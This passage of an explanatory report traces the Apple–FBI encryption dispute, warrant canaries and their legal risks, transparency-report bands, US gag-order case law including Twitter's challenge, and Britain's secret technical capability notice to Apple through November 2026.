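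| Necessity | Only Apple can sign software for an iPhone | The government had not shown that it had exhausted other means, including help from other agencies |

Apple had good evidence that similar demands would follow. Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, said he had 155 to 160 devices he would like to open. The Justice Department was already seeking Apple's help with locked phones in about a dozen other cases.

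The government's best reply on the burden was that Apple had created it. In its brief of 10 March, the department attributed the burden to a "deliberate marketing decision" to build products that the government could not search even with a warrant, according to The Intercept (2016). A company should not be able to escape a duty by designing a product that makes the duty hard to carry out. But this assumes that Apple had such a duty, and the two sides disagreed about that too. The government thought courts could order anything reasonable that Congress had not prohibited. In its reply brief of 15 March, Apple (2016) called this reading of the act an "all-powerful magic wand".

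### The judge in Brooklyn

Another magistrate judge, James Orenstein in Brooklyn, had spent months on this question. In October 2015 federal prosecutors asked him to order Apple to open the iPhone of Jun Feng, a methamphetamine defendant. Feng's phone ran an older version of iOS, so Apple could extract the data without writing new software. By then Apple had unlocked phones for the government under such orders at least 70 times. It told agents that it needed a court order and gave them technical wording to include.

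Orenstein refused to sign the order before hearing from Apple. In its first submission, Apple discussed only whether it could do the work and how burdensome that would be, so he had to ask separately for its view of the law. On 9 December, Apple began objecting to similar orders from other courts, according to an NPR report carried by Connecticut Public (2016).

Apple had insisted on formal orders for years without testing whether the courts had the power to issue them. That protected the company and left a record of each search, but the records did little for the public because courts handled the applications out of public view. The routine led to a dispute only after a judge raised doubts.

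Orenstein (2016) ruled for Apple in *Memorandum and Order* on 29 February, 13 days after Pym's order. He reasoned that an order is not "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" merely because no statute forbids it. On the government's reading, a court could issue such orders even if every member of Congress had voted against a bill to authorise them, because Congress would have rejected the bill without passing a prohibition. Orenstein thought this absurd and probably unconstitutional, since it would let judges legislate.

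Orenstein found that Congress had considered the subject. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, told telephone carriers how to help with surveillance but exempted "information services", a category he thought covered Apple. Congress had debated extending such duties but had not done so. On the day prosecutors filed the Brooklyn application, the FBI's director, James Comey, told a Senate committee that the administration was not seeking legislation. Orenstein concluded that the government would rather get the power from courts than risk an open debate. He accepted the government's point that congressional inaction alone proves little, but thought this history amounted to more than inaction.

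All three factors also went against the government. Feng had used his own phone, and Apple was declining to help with the search, not obstructing it. On the burden, Orenstein counted engineers' time and also a company's decisions about "the kind of corporation it aspires to be", whether or not a judge approved of them. He asked prosecutors if a court could use the act to make a drug manufacturer supply lethal injections against its conscience. They said it would depend on the facts, which he took as a sign that their theory had no limit. On necessity, he noted that prosecutors in the same district had told another judge a few months earlier that the Department of Homeland Security had technology that could get past an iPhone's passcode.

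Orenstein's ruling did not bind other judges, and a higher court might have disagreed with it. The government cited decisions that had compelled other companies, including a credit card issuer and a landlord, to help carry out warrants or produce evidence. But Pym's order demanded much more work than the one Orenstein refused to issue, so Apple could argue that the burden made Pym's order harder to justify.

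### Is writing code a form of speech?

Apple also argued that the order violated the First Amendment. A federal appeals court had held in 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, that computer code can be speech. Apple reasoned that an order to write code is therefore compelled speech, and that this code would contradict its publicly stated views about security. By signing the software, Apple would also be vouching for code it considered dangerous.

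The government replied that the order concerned what the software did. It argued that Apple could write the code in any style, that nobody outside Apple and the FBI needed to see it, and that Apple remained free to criticise the order. *Corley* gives this reply some support. The court in that case upheld a ban on distributing a program that broke DVD copy protection, reasoning that the ban targeted what the program did.

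Apple's speech claim looks weaker than its argument about the All Writs Act, and judges usually avoid a constitutional question if a statute settles the case. No court ruled on the speech claim, so it remains uncertain whether the government can make a company write software that the company considers harmful.

### How the case ended

Pym was due to hear both sides on 22 March. The afternoon before, prosecutors asked her to postpone the hearing because an "outside party" had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. According to U.S. District Court transcripts, Apple did not object but asked her to cancel the order. On 28 March the government reported that it had opened the phone, and Pym vacated the order at its request.

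The Brooklyn case continued for almost another month. The government had asked a district judge to overturn Orenstein's ruling, but it withdrew the request on 22 April after someone supplied Feng's passcode. As with many national security letters, the government dropped the demand before a higher court could rule on its power to make such demands.

The FBI kept the price of the method secret. Comey implied that it cost more than $1.3 million, and Senator Dianne Feinstein later put it at $900,000. The Associated Press and two other news organisations went to court to obtain the figure (Tucker, 2017, *AP, other media ask judge to order release of iPhone records*), but they lost.

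CBS News reported in April 2016, citing a law enforcement source, that investigators had so far found nothing significant on Farook's phone. Officials told CNN that the data was still useful because it showed no contact with other supporters of Islamic State, the group to which Malik had pledged allegiance. Ruling out accomplices helps a terrorism investigation, but it was not the evidence the application had led people to expect.

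### Had the FBI exhausted its own means?

Prosecutors had told Pym that only Apple could help. The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, examined that claim in *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018).

The unit of the FBI's technology division that led the search for a way into the phone handled devices mainly for criminal cases. Another unit in the division, the Remote Operations Unit, worked with outside vendors on hacking techniques for national security. Its chief knew that one vendor was almost 90 per cent of the way to opening phones like Farook's. He told the inspector general that nobody had asked for his unit's help, and that he contacted vendors only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the application. He asked the vendor to prioritise the work. It offered a possible solution on 16 March and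 demonstrated it to the FBI's leaders four days later.

The inspector general found that Comey's testimony and the court filings were accurate when made, because the FBI could not yet get into the phone. But the unit in charge had not pursued every option. It had asked colleagues what tools they already had without asking them to check with vendors, and it may have sought only methods that prosecutors could reveal in court. After a vendor unlocked the phone, the unit's chief complained to his counterpart, "Why did you do that for?" He admitted he was frustrated that the case against Apple could no longer go forward.

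Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had feared that this chief knew of a solution and kept quiet to win a ruling against Apple. The inspector general found no sign that anyone had concealed an existing method. EFF (2018) still saw the report as support for its suspicion that the FBI cared more about a precedent than about the phone. The unit chief's statements fit that suspicion, but the report does not show that the FBI's leaders thought the same way. The FBI disputed part of the account, saying the vendor had finished the method without prompting. The inspector general considered this inconsistent with the testimony of three FBI managers.

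The report supports Apple's argument on necessity. It also shows, two years later, an advantage of requiring a formal order. To get the order, an FBI agent had to swear that the FBI knew of no other feasible method, so an investigator could later check the claim. If Apple had quietly written the software, the FBI would not have had to make that claim in court.

### What the public thought

Polls from the first days of the dispute gave conflicting results. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 American adults between 18 and 21 February. Pew first told respondents that the FBI considered access to the phone important to its investigation, and that Apple thought unlocking it could compromise other users' security. Fifty-one per cent said Apple should unlock the phone, 38 per cent said it should not, and 11 per cent did not know.

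A Reuters/Ipsos poll asked whether people agreed with Apple's decision to oppose the court order. The introduction to the question included Apple's concern that helping once would lead to demands in cases unrelated to national security and expose users to hackers, but no argument for the FBI. Forty-six per cent agreed with Apple, 35 per cent disagreed and 20 per cent did not know.

Pew's wording was more balanced, so its poll is probably the better guide, and it suggests that prosecutors were right to expect public sympathy. But Pew asked about a single phone, which was how the government wanted people to see the case. The difference between the polls suggests that many people had no settled opinion and responded to whichever risk they had just heard about. Apple could do without a majority as long as it had enough support to keep its refusal from ruining its reputation, and it did.

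### What the refusal achieved

Apple never wrote the software the FBI wanted, paid no fine, and suffered no obvious lasting penalty, although Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott. The dispute also drew public attention to the FBI's theory of the All Writs Act, after courts had for years approved orders under it with little scrutiny. FBI Director James Comey told a congressional committee on 1 March that courts could not resolve the conflict between public safety and privacy.

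Congress did not resolve it either. In April 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein published a draft bill that would have required companies to decrypt data under a court order, but it never came to a vote. No appeals court ruled on the act, and Orenstein's was the only full ruling on the merits. The government could therefore still make the same legal argument, and Apple did not change its policy.

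A similar dispute arose within four years. In December 2019 a Saudi air force trainee killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, and Attorney General William Barr publicly pressed Apple to help open the gunman's two iPhones. Apple handed over account data but again refused to build a way into the phones, and the FBI opened them itself by May 2020. This time the government did not seek an order, perhaps because seeking one had not worked in 2016.

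After the government bought another method of unlocking the phone, the FBI told Apple nothing about the flaw that the vendor had exploited, saying that it had not bought the technical details. Apple therefore could not fix the flaw for other iPhone users. Like the rival in the worked example, the vendor gave the FBI what Apple would not. But its method was expensive and worked only on some models, while a ruling against Apple could have helped prosecutors across the country.

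### What a small firm would lack

Apple's lawyers included Theodore Olson, a former US solicitor general, and Marc Zwillinger, who had represented Yahoo in the secret surveillance case. They filed a full motion nine days after the order. By contrast, Levison had no lawyer at his July hearing.

The App Association (2016), a trade group for app developers, objected to the government's theory that it could compel any company that writes code as part of its regular business. A small software company might have a stronger legal argument than Apple that complying would be too burdensome, because losing six to ten engineers for a month could stop its other work. But it might still be unable to afford the case.

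Apple could also discuss the demand publicly because prosecutors had published it. Cook explained it to customers, and dozens of technology companies and advocacy groups then filed briefs supporting Apple. A gag order would have prevented most of that. Even without a gag order, few small firms could attract that much attention, and a firm that sold mainly to the government might not want it.

Apple also had time to fight the order in court. The FBI held the phone and Farook was dead, so the data would still be there after months of argument. Lavabit's customer, by contrast, was still sending email, and the government lost some of it with every day of delay. Pym's timetable let Apple contest the order before doing any work, whereas Yahoo had to start surveillance while its appeal was pending. Apple therefore never had to choose between obeying an order it thought unlawful and paying a daily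 fine.

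## Can a firm reveal a secret order by ceasing to deny it?

Unlike Apple in 2016, a firm under a gag order cannot tell its customers about the demand. Some firms prepare for this by regularly announcing that they have received no secret demands. If one arrives, they stop making the announcement so that readers can infer what happened. These announcements are called warrant canaries, after the birds that coal miners took underground because carbon monoxide made the birds ill before the miners.

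The idea appeared in 2002 on a mailing list for privacy-minded programmers. Librarians used it the same year, after the Patriot Act, by posting signs that said the FBI had not been there and told visitors to watch for the sign's removal.

### How a warrant canary works

The online storage company rsync.net has published a canary since 2006. rsync.net's *Warrant Canary* explains the method, which has six steps.

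1. The firm writes a dated statement that nobody has ever served a warrant on it or searched or seized its equipment.
2. It signs the text with a private cryptographic key. Readers can use the matching public key to check that the firm wrote it.
3. It adds recent news. The statement of 14 July 2025 included Reuters headlines and the previous day's baseball scores, so the firm could not have prepared it months earlier.
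4. It promises a new statement every week, so readers know when one is overdue.
5. If a secret order arrives, it stops updating the statement or takes it down.
6. Readers notice, and infer that an order has arrived.

rsync.net promises to obey secret warrants, including their secrecy provisions. It also warns that the scheme "is not infallible", because someone could force the company to sign a false statement.

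A firm that publishes a warrant canary every week can warn readers quickly, but it has only days to get legal advice after receiving an order. EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* recommends leaving at least a few months between the period that a statement covers and its publication. This gives the firm time to ask a court to confirm that it need not publish a false denial, which EFF prefers to quietly defying the gag.

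### Can the government make a firm lie?

A firm is not gagged until a secret order arrives, and EFF argues that no US law stops it from publishing a statement that lists the demands it has not received. Once the order arrives, that statement becomes false. The theory behind such a statement, called a warrant canary, is that the government can forbid speech more easily than it can compel a lie, so it can order the firm to keep quiet but cannot make it keep publishing the statement.

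The theory draws on Supreme Court cases about compelled speech. In 1943 the Court held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag, and in 1977 it held that New Hampshire could not require drivers to display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their number plates. Courts sometimes let the government require commercial statements, such as health warnings on cigarettes, but they have tended to require that the statements be true.

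Just Security's *Twitter’s First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question* discusses a case in which Robert Sack, a federal appeals judge, compared forced speech with forced silence in 2011. Writing only for himself, he suggested that the law might limit forced speech more strictly, but went no further. He thought Galileo's dispute with the Church would be less infamous if the Church had only forbidden him to say that the earth moves, instead of making him say that it doesn't.

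Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, argued that a court should apply strict scrutiny to an order forcing a firm to keep publishing a false canary. The government would then have to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest as well. It already lets firms report secret demands in broad numerical ranges, so a judge might ask why it needs a firm to lie. Officials could answer that even a range would reveal that a firm had received its first order. Wexler also conceded that judges willing to uphold the gag itself would probably uphold a forced canary too.

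No court has publicly ruled on whether the government can force a firm to keep a false canary in place, or punish it for taking one down. Some specialists expect firms to lose. Moxie Marlinspike, a security researcher and developer of encrypted messaging software, wrote in 2014 that every lawyer he had asked thought removing a canary would probably have the same legal consequences as openly announcing the order. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in 2015 that courts "generally aren't impressed by this sort of thing".

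The sceptics have a good point about purpose. The statute on national security letters forbids a recipient to "disclose to any person" that the FBI has asked for records, and a firm that has told readers how to interpret a missing statement discloses that fact when it removes the statement. The government could also argue, as it did about the encryption on Apple's phones, that the firm created the difficulty itself. The compelled-speech argument is still serious, because punishing a firm for removing a false statement in effect orders it to lie, but a firm that relies on this argument takes a legal risk.

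Australia avoids the question by forbidding the denial as well. A 2015 law on data retention makes it an offence to disclose the "existence or non-existence" of a journalist information warrant, which investigators need to search a journalist's communications records for a source. A 1995 law applies a similar rule to interception warrants. A firm cannot lawfully announce that it has received no such warrant, so it has no statement to remove when one arrives. These laws cover particular kinds of warrant and do not ban every canary.

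### What happened when canaries disappeared

On 5 November 2013 Apple wrote in a report on government requests, "Apple has never received an order under Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act." The NSA used Section 215 to collect Americans' call records in bulk. In September 2014 the news site GigaOm noticed that the sentence was missing from Apple's two most recent reports, and suggested that Apple had received such an order.

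Wexler thought the sentence's removal was probably a false alarm caused by a change in the format of Apple's reports. Apple may also have had a legal reason to remove it. The company had reported receiving between 0 and 249 national security requests in the first half of 2013, and the government later argued that a firm that has received one kind of secret demand cannot legally deny receiving another. On that view, Apple would have had to drop the sentence even if it was still true.

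Reddit published its report for 2015 on 31 March 2016 without the canary that had appeared in the previous one. When users asked about it, the chief executive, Steve Huffman, replied that he had been "advised not to say anything one way or the other", according to Fortune (2016). He might have said this because Reddit had received a secret order, or because a lawyer thought it unwise to discuss canaries.

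In 2015 EFF and four partners, including Merrill's Calyx Institute, set up Canary Watch, a website that tracked these statements. It began with eleven canaries and had almost seventy a year later. The partners closed it in May 2016. EFF said that the project had achieved its goals and run its course, and that no government request or court order had prompted the closure. EFF also said the canaries were hard to interpret. Firms updated them days or weeks late, moved them to new addresses, or changed the grammar. Some canaries vanished and came back unchanged, and others disappeared along with the whole website. Almost every canary had a different format, which made automatic monitoring difficult.

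Pinterest gave one of the more persuasive signals. It had reported "National Security: 0" every quarter since 2013, but in 2015 it began reporting a range of 0–249 every six months. EFF thought this strongly implied that Pinterest had received a demand, since a firm that had received none could have kept reporting zero.

In at least one case, a lapsed canary meant a secret order. Riseup, a collective that provides email to activists, failed to renew its canary in 2016 because it had received sealed warrants. It later published a new version that omitted the statement that Riseup was under no gag order. A firm that has stated it has "never" received an order can use the signal only once.

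The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, removed its canary in February 2024 after an informal approach. An accompanying note mentioned a "voluntary enquiry from a state authority" that required confidentiality. A canary can therefore expose requests that involve no legal order, if the firm worded it to cover them.

Sayari's *Warrant Canary* (2026) lists ten statements as of 30 June 2026, including that the company, which sells data about other companies, had received no secret court orders and no "informal requests" to share customer data with a government agency. Sayari also denies changing its encryption "under government compulsion", but that would remain true if it had made a change voluntarily at an official's request. A separate statement, that Sayari has weakened no security control in its audited systems, partly closes this gap. An AI lab that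 published a canary about its safety policy would also have to cover changes it made voluntarily at a government's request.

### Reading a missing canary

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 firms each year publish a general statement that they have received no secret demand. During one year, 20 of them receive such a demand, and 18 of those stop publishing the statement. The other two keep publishing it, out of carelessness or because someone has ordered them to. Of the 980 firms that received no demand, 49 also stop, for the reasons in the table.

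| Why the statement disappeared | One general statement, loosely scheduled | Separate statements, fixed dates and outside witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| A secret order arrived | 18 | 18 |
| A lawyer thought the practice too risky | 10 | 10 |
| Someone forgot, or redesigned the website | 25 | 3 |
| The firm changed its wording or format | 14 | 3 |
| Total | 67 | 34 |
| Share caused by an order | 27% | 53% |

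When a firm removes the loose statement, the chance that it has received an order rises from 2 per cent to 27, so a reader should still think it more likely than not that no order arrived. The chance falls to about 0.2 per cent if the statement stays up, because only two of the 933 firms that keep it have received an order.

The second column reflects three improvements. Fixed dates reduce lapses, because readers know when to complain and the firm knows they are watching. But each canary must stay valid until the next is due. Sayari reissues its canary quarterly and each one is valid for 90 days, but 90 days from 30 June is 28 September, two days before the quarter ends. A firm that renewed a 90-day canary on the last day of each quarter would therefore raise a false alarm.

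If a firm publishes a separate statement for each type of order and one disappears while the others stay, somebody probably removed it deliberately, because a forgotten update or a broken web page would affect them all. Outside witnesses can keep dated copies, as Canary Watch did, and show exactly which words changed. Requiring several signatures can also make a false statement harder to obtain. In 2014 the storage company SpiderOak introduced a canary that three people in different places had to sign, so an agency that wanted it to keep appearing would need all three signatures.

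Even this design did not prevent confusion. In August 2018, Schneier on Security's *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died* reported that the canary had died. Someone writing on the company's behalf replied in the comments that it had received no letter, warrant or subpoena and had not removed the canary. A reader answered, "I don't believe you!" Once people suspect a gag order, a denial does little to reassure them, because they think the firm may be lying under orders.

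None of these improvements stops a cautious lawyer, worried about unsettled law, from telling a firm to drop its canary whether or not it has received an order. Separate statements also have a legal problem. In early 2015 the government conceded in court that a firm could say it had never received any national security demand, if that was true. But it maintained that a firm that had received one could not reveal its type, "even by implication", according to Just Security's *US Government Makes Slight Concession in Twitter’s Warrant-Canary Suit*. A firm that accepted this view would have to remove every line about national security demands when it received its first demand, so readers could not tell which type it was.

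### Reporting in bands

Firms can also lawfully publish counts of the demands they receive, usually in a transparency report. At first, the government allowed companies to publish only a total that mixed national security demands with ordinary police requests. Google, Yahoo, Facebook and others challenged this in the FISA court in 2013 and settled in January 2014. Deputy Attorney General James Cole wrote to five companies, setting out the ranges in which they could report secret demands. They had to wait six months before publishing and stay silent for two years about the first order of its kind for a new product or service.

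In June 2015 Congress wrote a more generous version into the USA FREEDOM Act, which lets firms under a gag choose among four formats.

| How often | What the firm counts | Width of the bands |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | National security letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders, each separately, with some further detail | 1,000 (0–999 and so on) |
| Twice a year | The same three categories, with less detail | 500 (0–499 and so on) |
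| Twice a year | All national security demands together | 250 (0–249 and so on) |
| Once a year | All national security demands together | 100 (0–99 and so on) |

The lowest band always includes zero. Suppose a firm received one FISA order for content, three for other data and no national security letters. Under the second format, it would report 0–499 in all three categories, as would a firm with 499 in each, so it could not reveal that it had received no letters. According to FindLaw's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders*, the act also lets the government and a firm agree on another form of publication.

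The bands can reveal that a firm has received a demand. They apply only to firms under a gag, and a firm with no demands could report zero, so EFF reasoned that a firm reporting 0–249 must have received at least one. The law firm ZwillGen likewise argued in 2014 that nothing could prohibit an accurate canary. The lawful format can therefore send much the same signal as a removed canary, with far less legal risk. However, the signal is slower and vaguer, and a cautious firm may adopt the bands without having received any demands.

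### How courts have treated gag orders

A gag order is a prior restraint, which forbids speech before it occurs. American courts treat prior restraints with deep suspicion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censorship board, the Supreme Court required three safeguards. The censor may restrain speech only briefly before a judge reviews the decision, the review must be prompt, and the censor must go to court and prove its case.

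The main dispute over national security letters has been whether these safeguards apply to them. In 2008, in the case Merrill had started, the federal appeals court in New York held that they did. It upheld the gag law only by reading into it a requirement that the government go to court and justify the gag if a recipient tells the FBI that it wants to speak.

In March 2013 Judge Susan Illston in San Francisco went further and struck down the gag provision. She held that it lacked the *Freedman* safeguards and was too broad, because it banned recipients from revealing that a letter existed even when hiding its contents would have been enough. Her order did not take effect during the government's appeal, and the 2015 act changed the law before the appeal ended.

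The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld the amended law in 2017. It applied strict scrutiny, and found the law narrow enough for several reasons. A senior FBI official has to certify that disclosure may cause one of four harms:

- danger to national security
- interference with an investigation
- interference with diplomatic relations
- danger to someone's life or safety

The FBI must also consider each recipient individually, including the size of its customer base, since disclosing that a very small provider received a letter may identify the target. A recipient can ask for judicial review, and the government must then show that the gag is still necessary. The judges doubted that the *Freedman* requirements applied but found that the law met them.

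The procedure works only while few recipients use it. The FBI issued more than 15,000 letters about Americans in 2012, and had said that it could not function if it had to review a large share of them. Government lawyers told the courts that hardly any recipients wanted to speak. Wexler replied that the number of objections is a poor measure of how many do, because some recipients cannot afford a lawyer or fear reprisals, and none can look for allies without breaking the gag. If firms routinely objected, the FBI would have to choose which gags were worth defending.

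Challenging a gag order does not necessarily delay the demand for data that it conceals. When special counsel Jack Smith obtained a warrant for Donald Trump's Twitter account, a judge barred the company from telling Trump. Twitter, by then renamed X, asked the Supreme Court to consider whether a court must rule on a challenge to a gag order before making a provider hand over the data. In its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the Department of Justice urged the justices not to take the case, and Law & Crime reported that they declined it without explanation.

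### Twitter's challenge to the bands

Twitter had not joined the 2014 settlement. On 1 April 2014 it sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including zero where that was true, or narrower ranges such as 1–99. The FBI took more than five months to reply that the figures were classified. It offered to let Twitter describe the affected accounts as an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users. Twitter sued in October 2014.

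The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, initially ruled against the government, finding in 2017 that the restrictions were unconstitutional on the evidence before her. In the Northern District of California's *Twitter, Inc. v. Holder et al*, she complained that the government had offered nothing "beyond a generalized explanation" of the harm. She also told the government to go ahead with security clearances for two of Twitter's outside lawyers. One of them, Lee Rubin, passed the background check, but the FBI still refused to show him the classified evidence because he had no "need to know" it.

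The government then persuaded the judge with a more detailed classified statement, and she ruled against Twitter in 2020. The Ninth Circuit upheld her decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* on 6 March 2023. Judge Daniel Bress applied strict scrutiny, as in the 2017 case, and accepted that Twitter had a First Amendment interest in the subject. But he found that hostile groups could learn from precise figures which services the government was watching and which were safe to use. If Twitter published its figures, other firms would do the same, and adversaries could combine the figures into a full picture.

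Bress also disagreed with the New York court by holding that the *Freedman* safeguards do not apply when the government restricts classified information that it gave the firm. He compared Twitter to a grand jury witness, whom the law may forbid from repeating what other witnesses said. Canaries complicate this comparison because, as Wexler had pointed out, a firm with a canary was already speaking before the government contacted it, so a gag interrupts speech that did not come from the government.

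The ruling depended mainly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers never saw, much as Yahoo had to look for errors in procedures it could not read. A third judge, Lawrence VanDyke, thought the public evidence was enough. EFF called the decision "disappointing" and "dangerous". The security argument looks weaker because the figures were already more than nine years old. The government also lets firms that have never received a demand say so, although it admits that this may tell terrorists which services are safe.

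According to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 January 2024, almost ten years after Twitter submitted its draft. Twitter had more success with individual letters. In 2017 it disclosed some that it had received and said it was using the 2015 act to seek the release of others.

The appeals court did not decide whether the government may force a firm to publish a false statement. But its reasoning makes a canary with a separate line for each type of order hard to defend. Bress relied on an FBI official's warning that adversaries would learn "whether or when the recipient received a particular type of process at all". A firm in California that has received one national security letter can therefore expect to lose if it claims a right to announce that it has received no FISA orders. A firm that has received nothing can still say so, but whether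 it may legally stop saying so later remains untested.

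## What can a firm do when a secret order tells it to change its product?

A firm that may not reveal a secret order can still withdraw the product the order concerns, and its customers will notice. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering in Britain its strongest encryption for iCloud data, Advanced Data Protection, after the government secretly ordered it to keep the ability to provide access to such data.

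Most of the American demands were for records or for help with one investigation. The British order concerned a product that Apple sold to the public, so the dispute is the closest precedent for a secret demand that an AI lab change a model.

Under iCloud's standard protection, Apple keeps the decryption keys in its data centres and can use them when a warrant requires it. With Advanced Data Protection, the keys to most data, including backups and photos, stay on the customer's devices, so Apple has no readable copy of that data to hand over.

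### How a technical capability notice works

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. The notice prepares the firm for warrants that may arrive later, but does not itself obtain anyone's data. The broad definition of an operator covers providers of email, messaging and cloud storage. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) describes the procedure.

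1. Officials consult the firm, at first informally and often long before any notice. The Home Secretary must consider the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and whether the change is technically feasible.
2. The Home Secretary decides that the notice is necessary and proportionate.
3. A Judicial Commissioner reviews that decision on the principles of judicial review, which test whether a decision was lawful and rational. If the commissioner refuses, the Home Secretary can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose refusal is final.
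4. The firm receives the notice in writing. It lapses after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it or adds requirements.
5. The firm has 28 days to ask for a review, according to the Technical Advisory Board, which advises on the notice's feasibility and cost. A Judicial Commissioner considers whether it is proportionate. The Home Secretary then confirms, changes or revokes it, normally within 180 days.

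During a review, the firm does not have to make the changes it has objected to. But it must not make any change that would reduce its ability to help with warrants, so it cannot strengthen its encryption in the meantime.

A notice can require a firm to be able to remove encryption only if the firm applied it, or someone applied it on the firm's behalf, and only where removal is reasonably practicable. It can apply to companies outside Britain and require them to act abroad. Section 255 of the act forbids the recipient and its staff from disclosing the notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission. The government can enforce this duty in the civil courts.

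As section 255 is worded, a firm's duty of secrecy begins only when it receives a notice, although other duties of confidence may cover the earlier talks. A firm could also comply voluntarily during those talks. If it agreed never to launch an encrypted product, there would be no notice for a commissioner to approve or a court to examine. The power to issue notices exists to make warrants workable, so the government could not simply use a notice to tell an AI lab what its models should refuse to do.

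### From the leak to the second notice

The Home Secretary gave Apple the notice in January 2025. On 7 February the Washington Post revealed it, citing a former White House security adviser among others. The Post reported that the notice demanded a blanket ability to view encrypted material, including that of users abroad. It predicted that Apple would stop offering the feature in Britain rather than break its promises to customers. Apple did so later that month, without giving a reason. Since the notice reportedly covered other countries too, withdrawing the feature in Britain would not have satisfied it.

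Apple also challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance powers. According to the tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the government asked the judges on 28 February to keep the existence of the claim private. On 5 March it asked them not to list the hearing publicly, even without the parties' names.

The judges refused to keep the case entirely secret, calling a hearing that nobody knew about "a truly extraordinary step". On 10 March the tribunal's website announced a hearing, with a case number and the judges' names. By then the Financial Times had reported Apple's challenge, and ten media organisations, several campaign groups and five members of the US Congress had written to the tribunal to argue for openness. On 7 April the judges allowed publication of the "bare details", which were that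 Apple was suing the Home Secretary over the power to issue these notices. They did not confirm that Apple had received one. Only Apple and the Home Office received the full reasons, according to *PI Apple TCN Challenge* by Privacy International, a campaign group that had brought its own case with the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals.

Meanwhile, American politicians were pressing the British government. Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, wrote on 25 February of her "grave concern" that a foreign country might force access to Americans' data. President Trump told The Spectator that the demand was something "you hear about with China". In July the Financial Times quoted a British official who said the matter had annoyed the US vice president and the Home Office would have to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had "agreed to drop its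 mandate".

The Home Office then issued a new order in September, the Financial Times reported. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* described the order as covering only British users. On 6 October, with both sides' agreement, the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances". Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, suggested that Apple might have doubted it could defeat the narrower order.

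If so, Apple changed its mind. It brought a second claim in July 2026, and Liberty (2026) made the claim public in August after the tribunal notified the campaigners.

### What the tribunal decided in November 2026

On 19 November the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. The Home Secretary had argued that confirming it would damage national security. The judges found that she had not shown this, because "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They noted that Google's chatbot would supply the answer.

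The government had also departed from its own policy of neither confirming nor denying such notices. The Times and the Financial Times had attributed their information to official sources, and the judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the briefings. The Home Office said leak investigations had found no source, but gave the tribunal no details of those investigations.

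The government had made another exception for American officials. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) quoted a letter in which Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson said that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staff but had prohibited it from giving Congress further details. The Home Secretary could therefore choose which parts of the American government Apple could brief.

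The contents of the notice remain secret, and nobody has ruled on whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The judges said they could decide two of Apple's five grounds entirely in public. One is whether the power extends to interception outside Britain. The other is whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers, which comes close to asking whether ministers can veto a product design.

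*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that, as of 21 November, new British users still could not turn on the feature, and Apple had told existing users that they would eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts. Apple had set no deadline.

### How Google and Meta answered

Wyden's office also asked other companies whether Britain had sent them a notice. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, replied on 17 March 2025 that it had not received one, according to Digital Watch's *Google states it has not received UK request to weaken encryption*. Google would say only that it could not disclose a notice if it had received one.

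When Wyden published this exchange in late July, people read Google's reply much as they would a missing warrant canary. A press release from a British digital-rights group, now titled *Senator calls for US to pressure UK over Attacks on Encryption* (2025), reported that Google had refused to deny receiving a notice. By 31 July the group had to revise the release and its headline because Google had told the press that it had received no notice. TechSpot's *Google says it never received a UK demand for encryption backdoor* reported both the initial refusal and the later denial.

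The inference was reasonable but wrong. Google had received no notice, so it had no duty of secrecy and could have denied receiving one from the start, as Meta did. Each firm that truthfully says it has no notice makes it more likely that a firm refusing to answer has one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator asks 100 firms, and the ten that have notices all refuse to answer. If 18 of the other 90 also refuse out of caution, 10 of the 28 refusals, or 36 per cent, come from firms with notices. If only nine of the 90 refuse, the share rises to 10 of 19, or 53 per cent.

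A denial also goes out of date, as a warrant canary does. Meta's covers the period to March 2025 and Google's the period to July 2025, so neither rules out a later notice. If a firm never says whether it has received a notice, its silence doesn't reveal one, but its customers also can't tell when one has arrived.

In June 2025, WhatsApp applied to join Apple's case, but the tribunal refused, according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*.

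### The government's case for secrecy

The Home Office's code gives two reasons for not naming the companies that receive notices. Criminals who learned what the police could do might switch to another provider, and publicity might harm the companies' business. The policy of neither confirming nor denying also has to apply to every company, because if ministers denied false reports about Google, their silence about Apple would confirm that the reports about Apple were true.

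In February 2026 the Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information law, also accepted this policy in the Apple dispute, finding that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held information about the notice. The ICO's decision, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), relied on an exemption for information connected with the security agencies.

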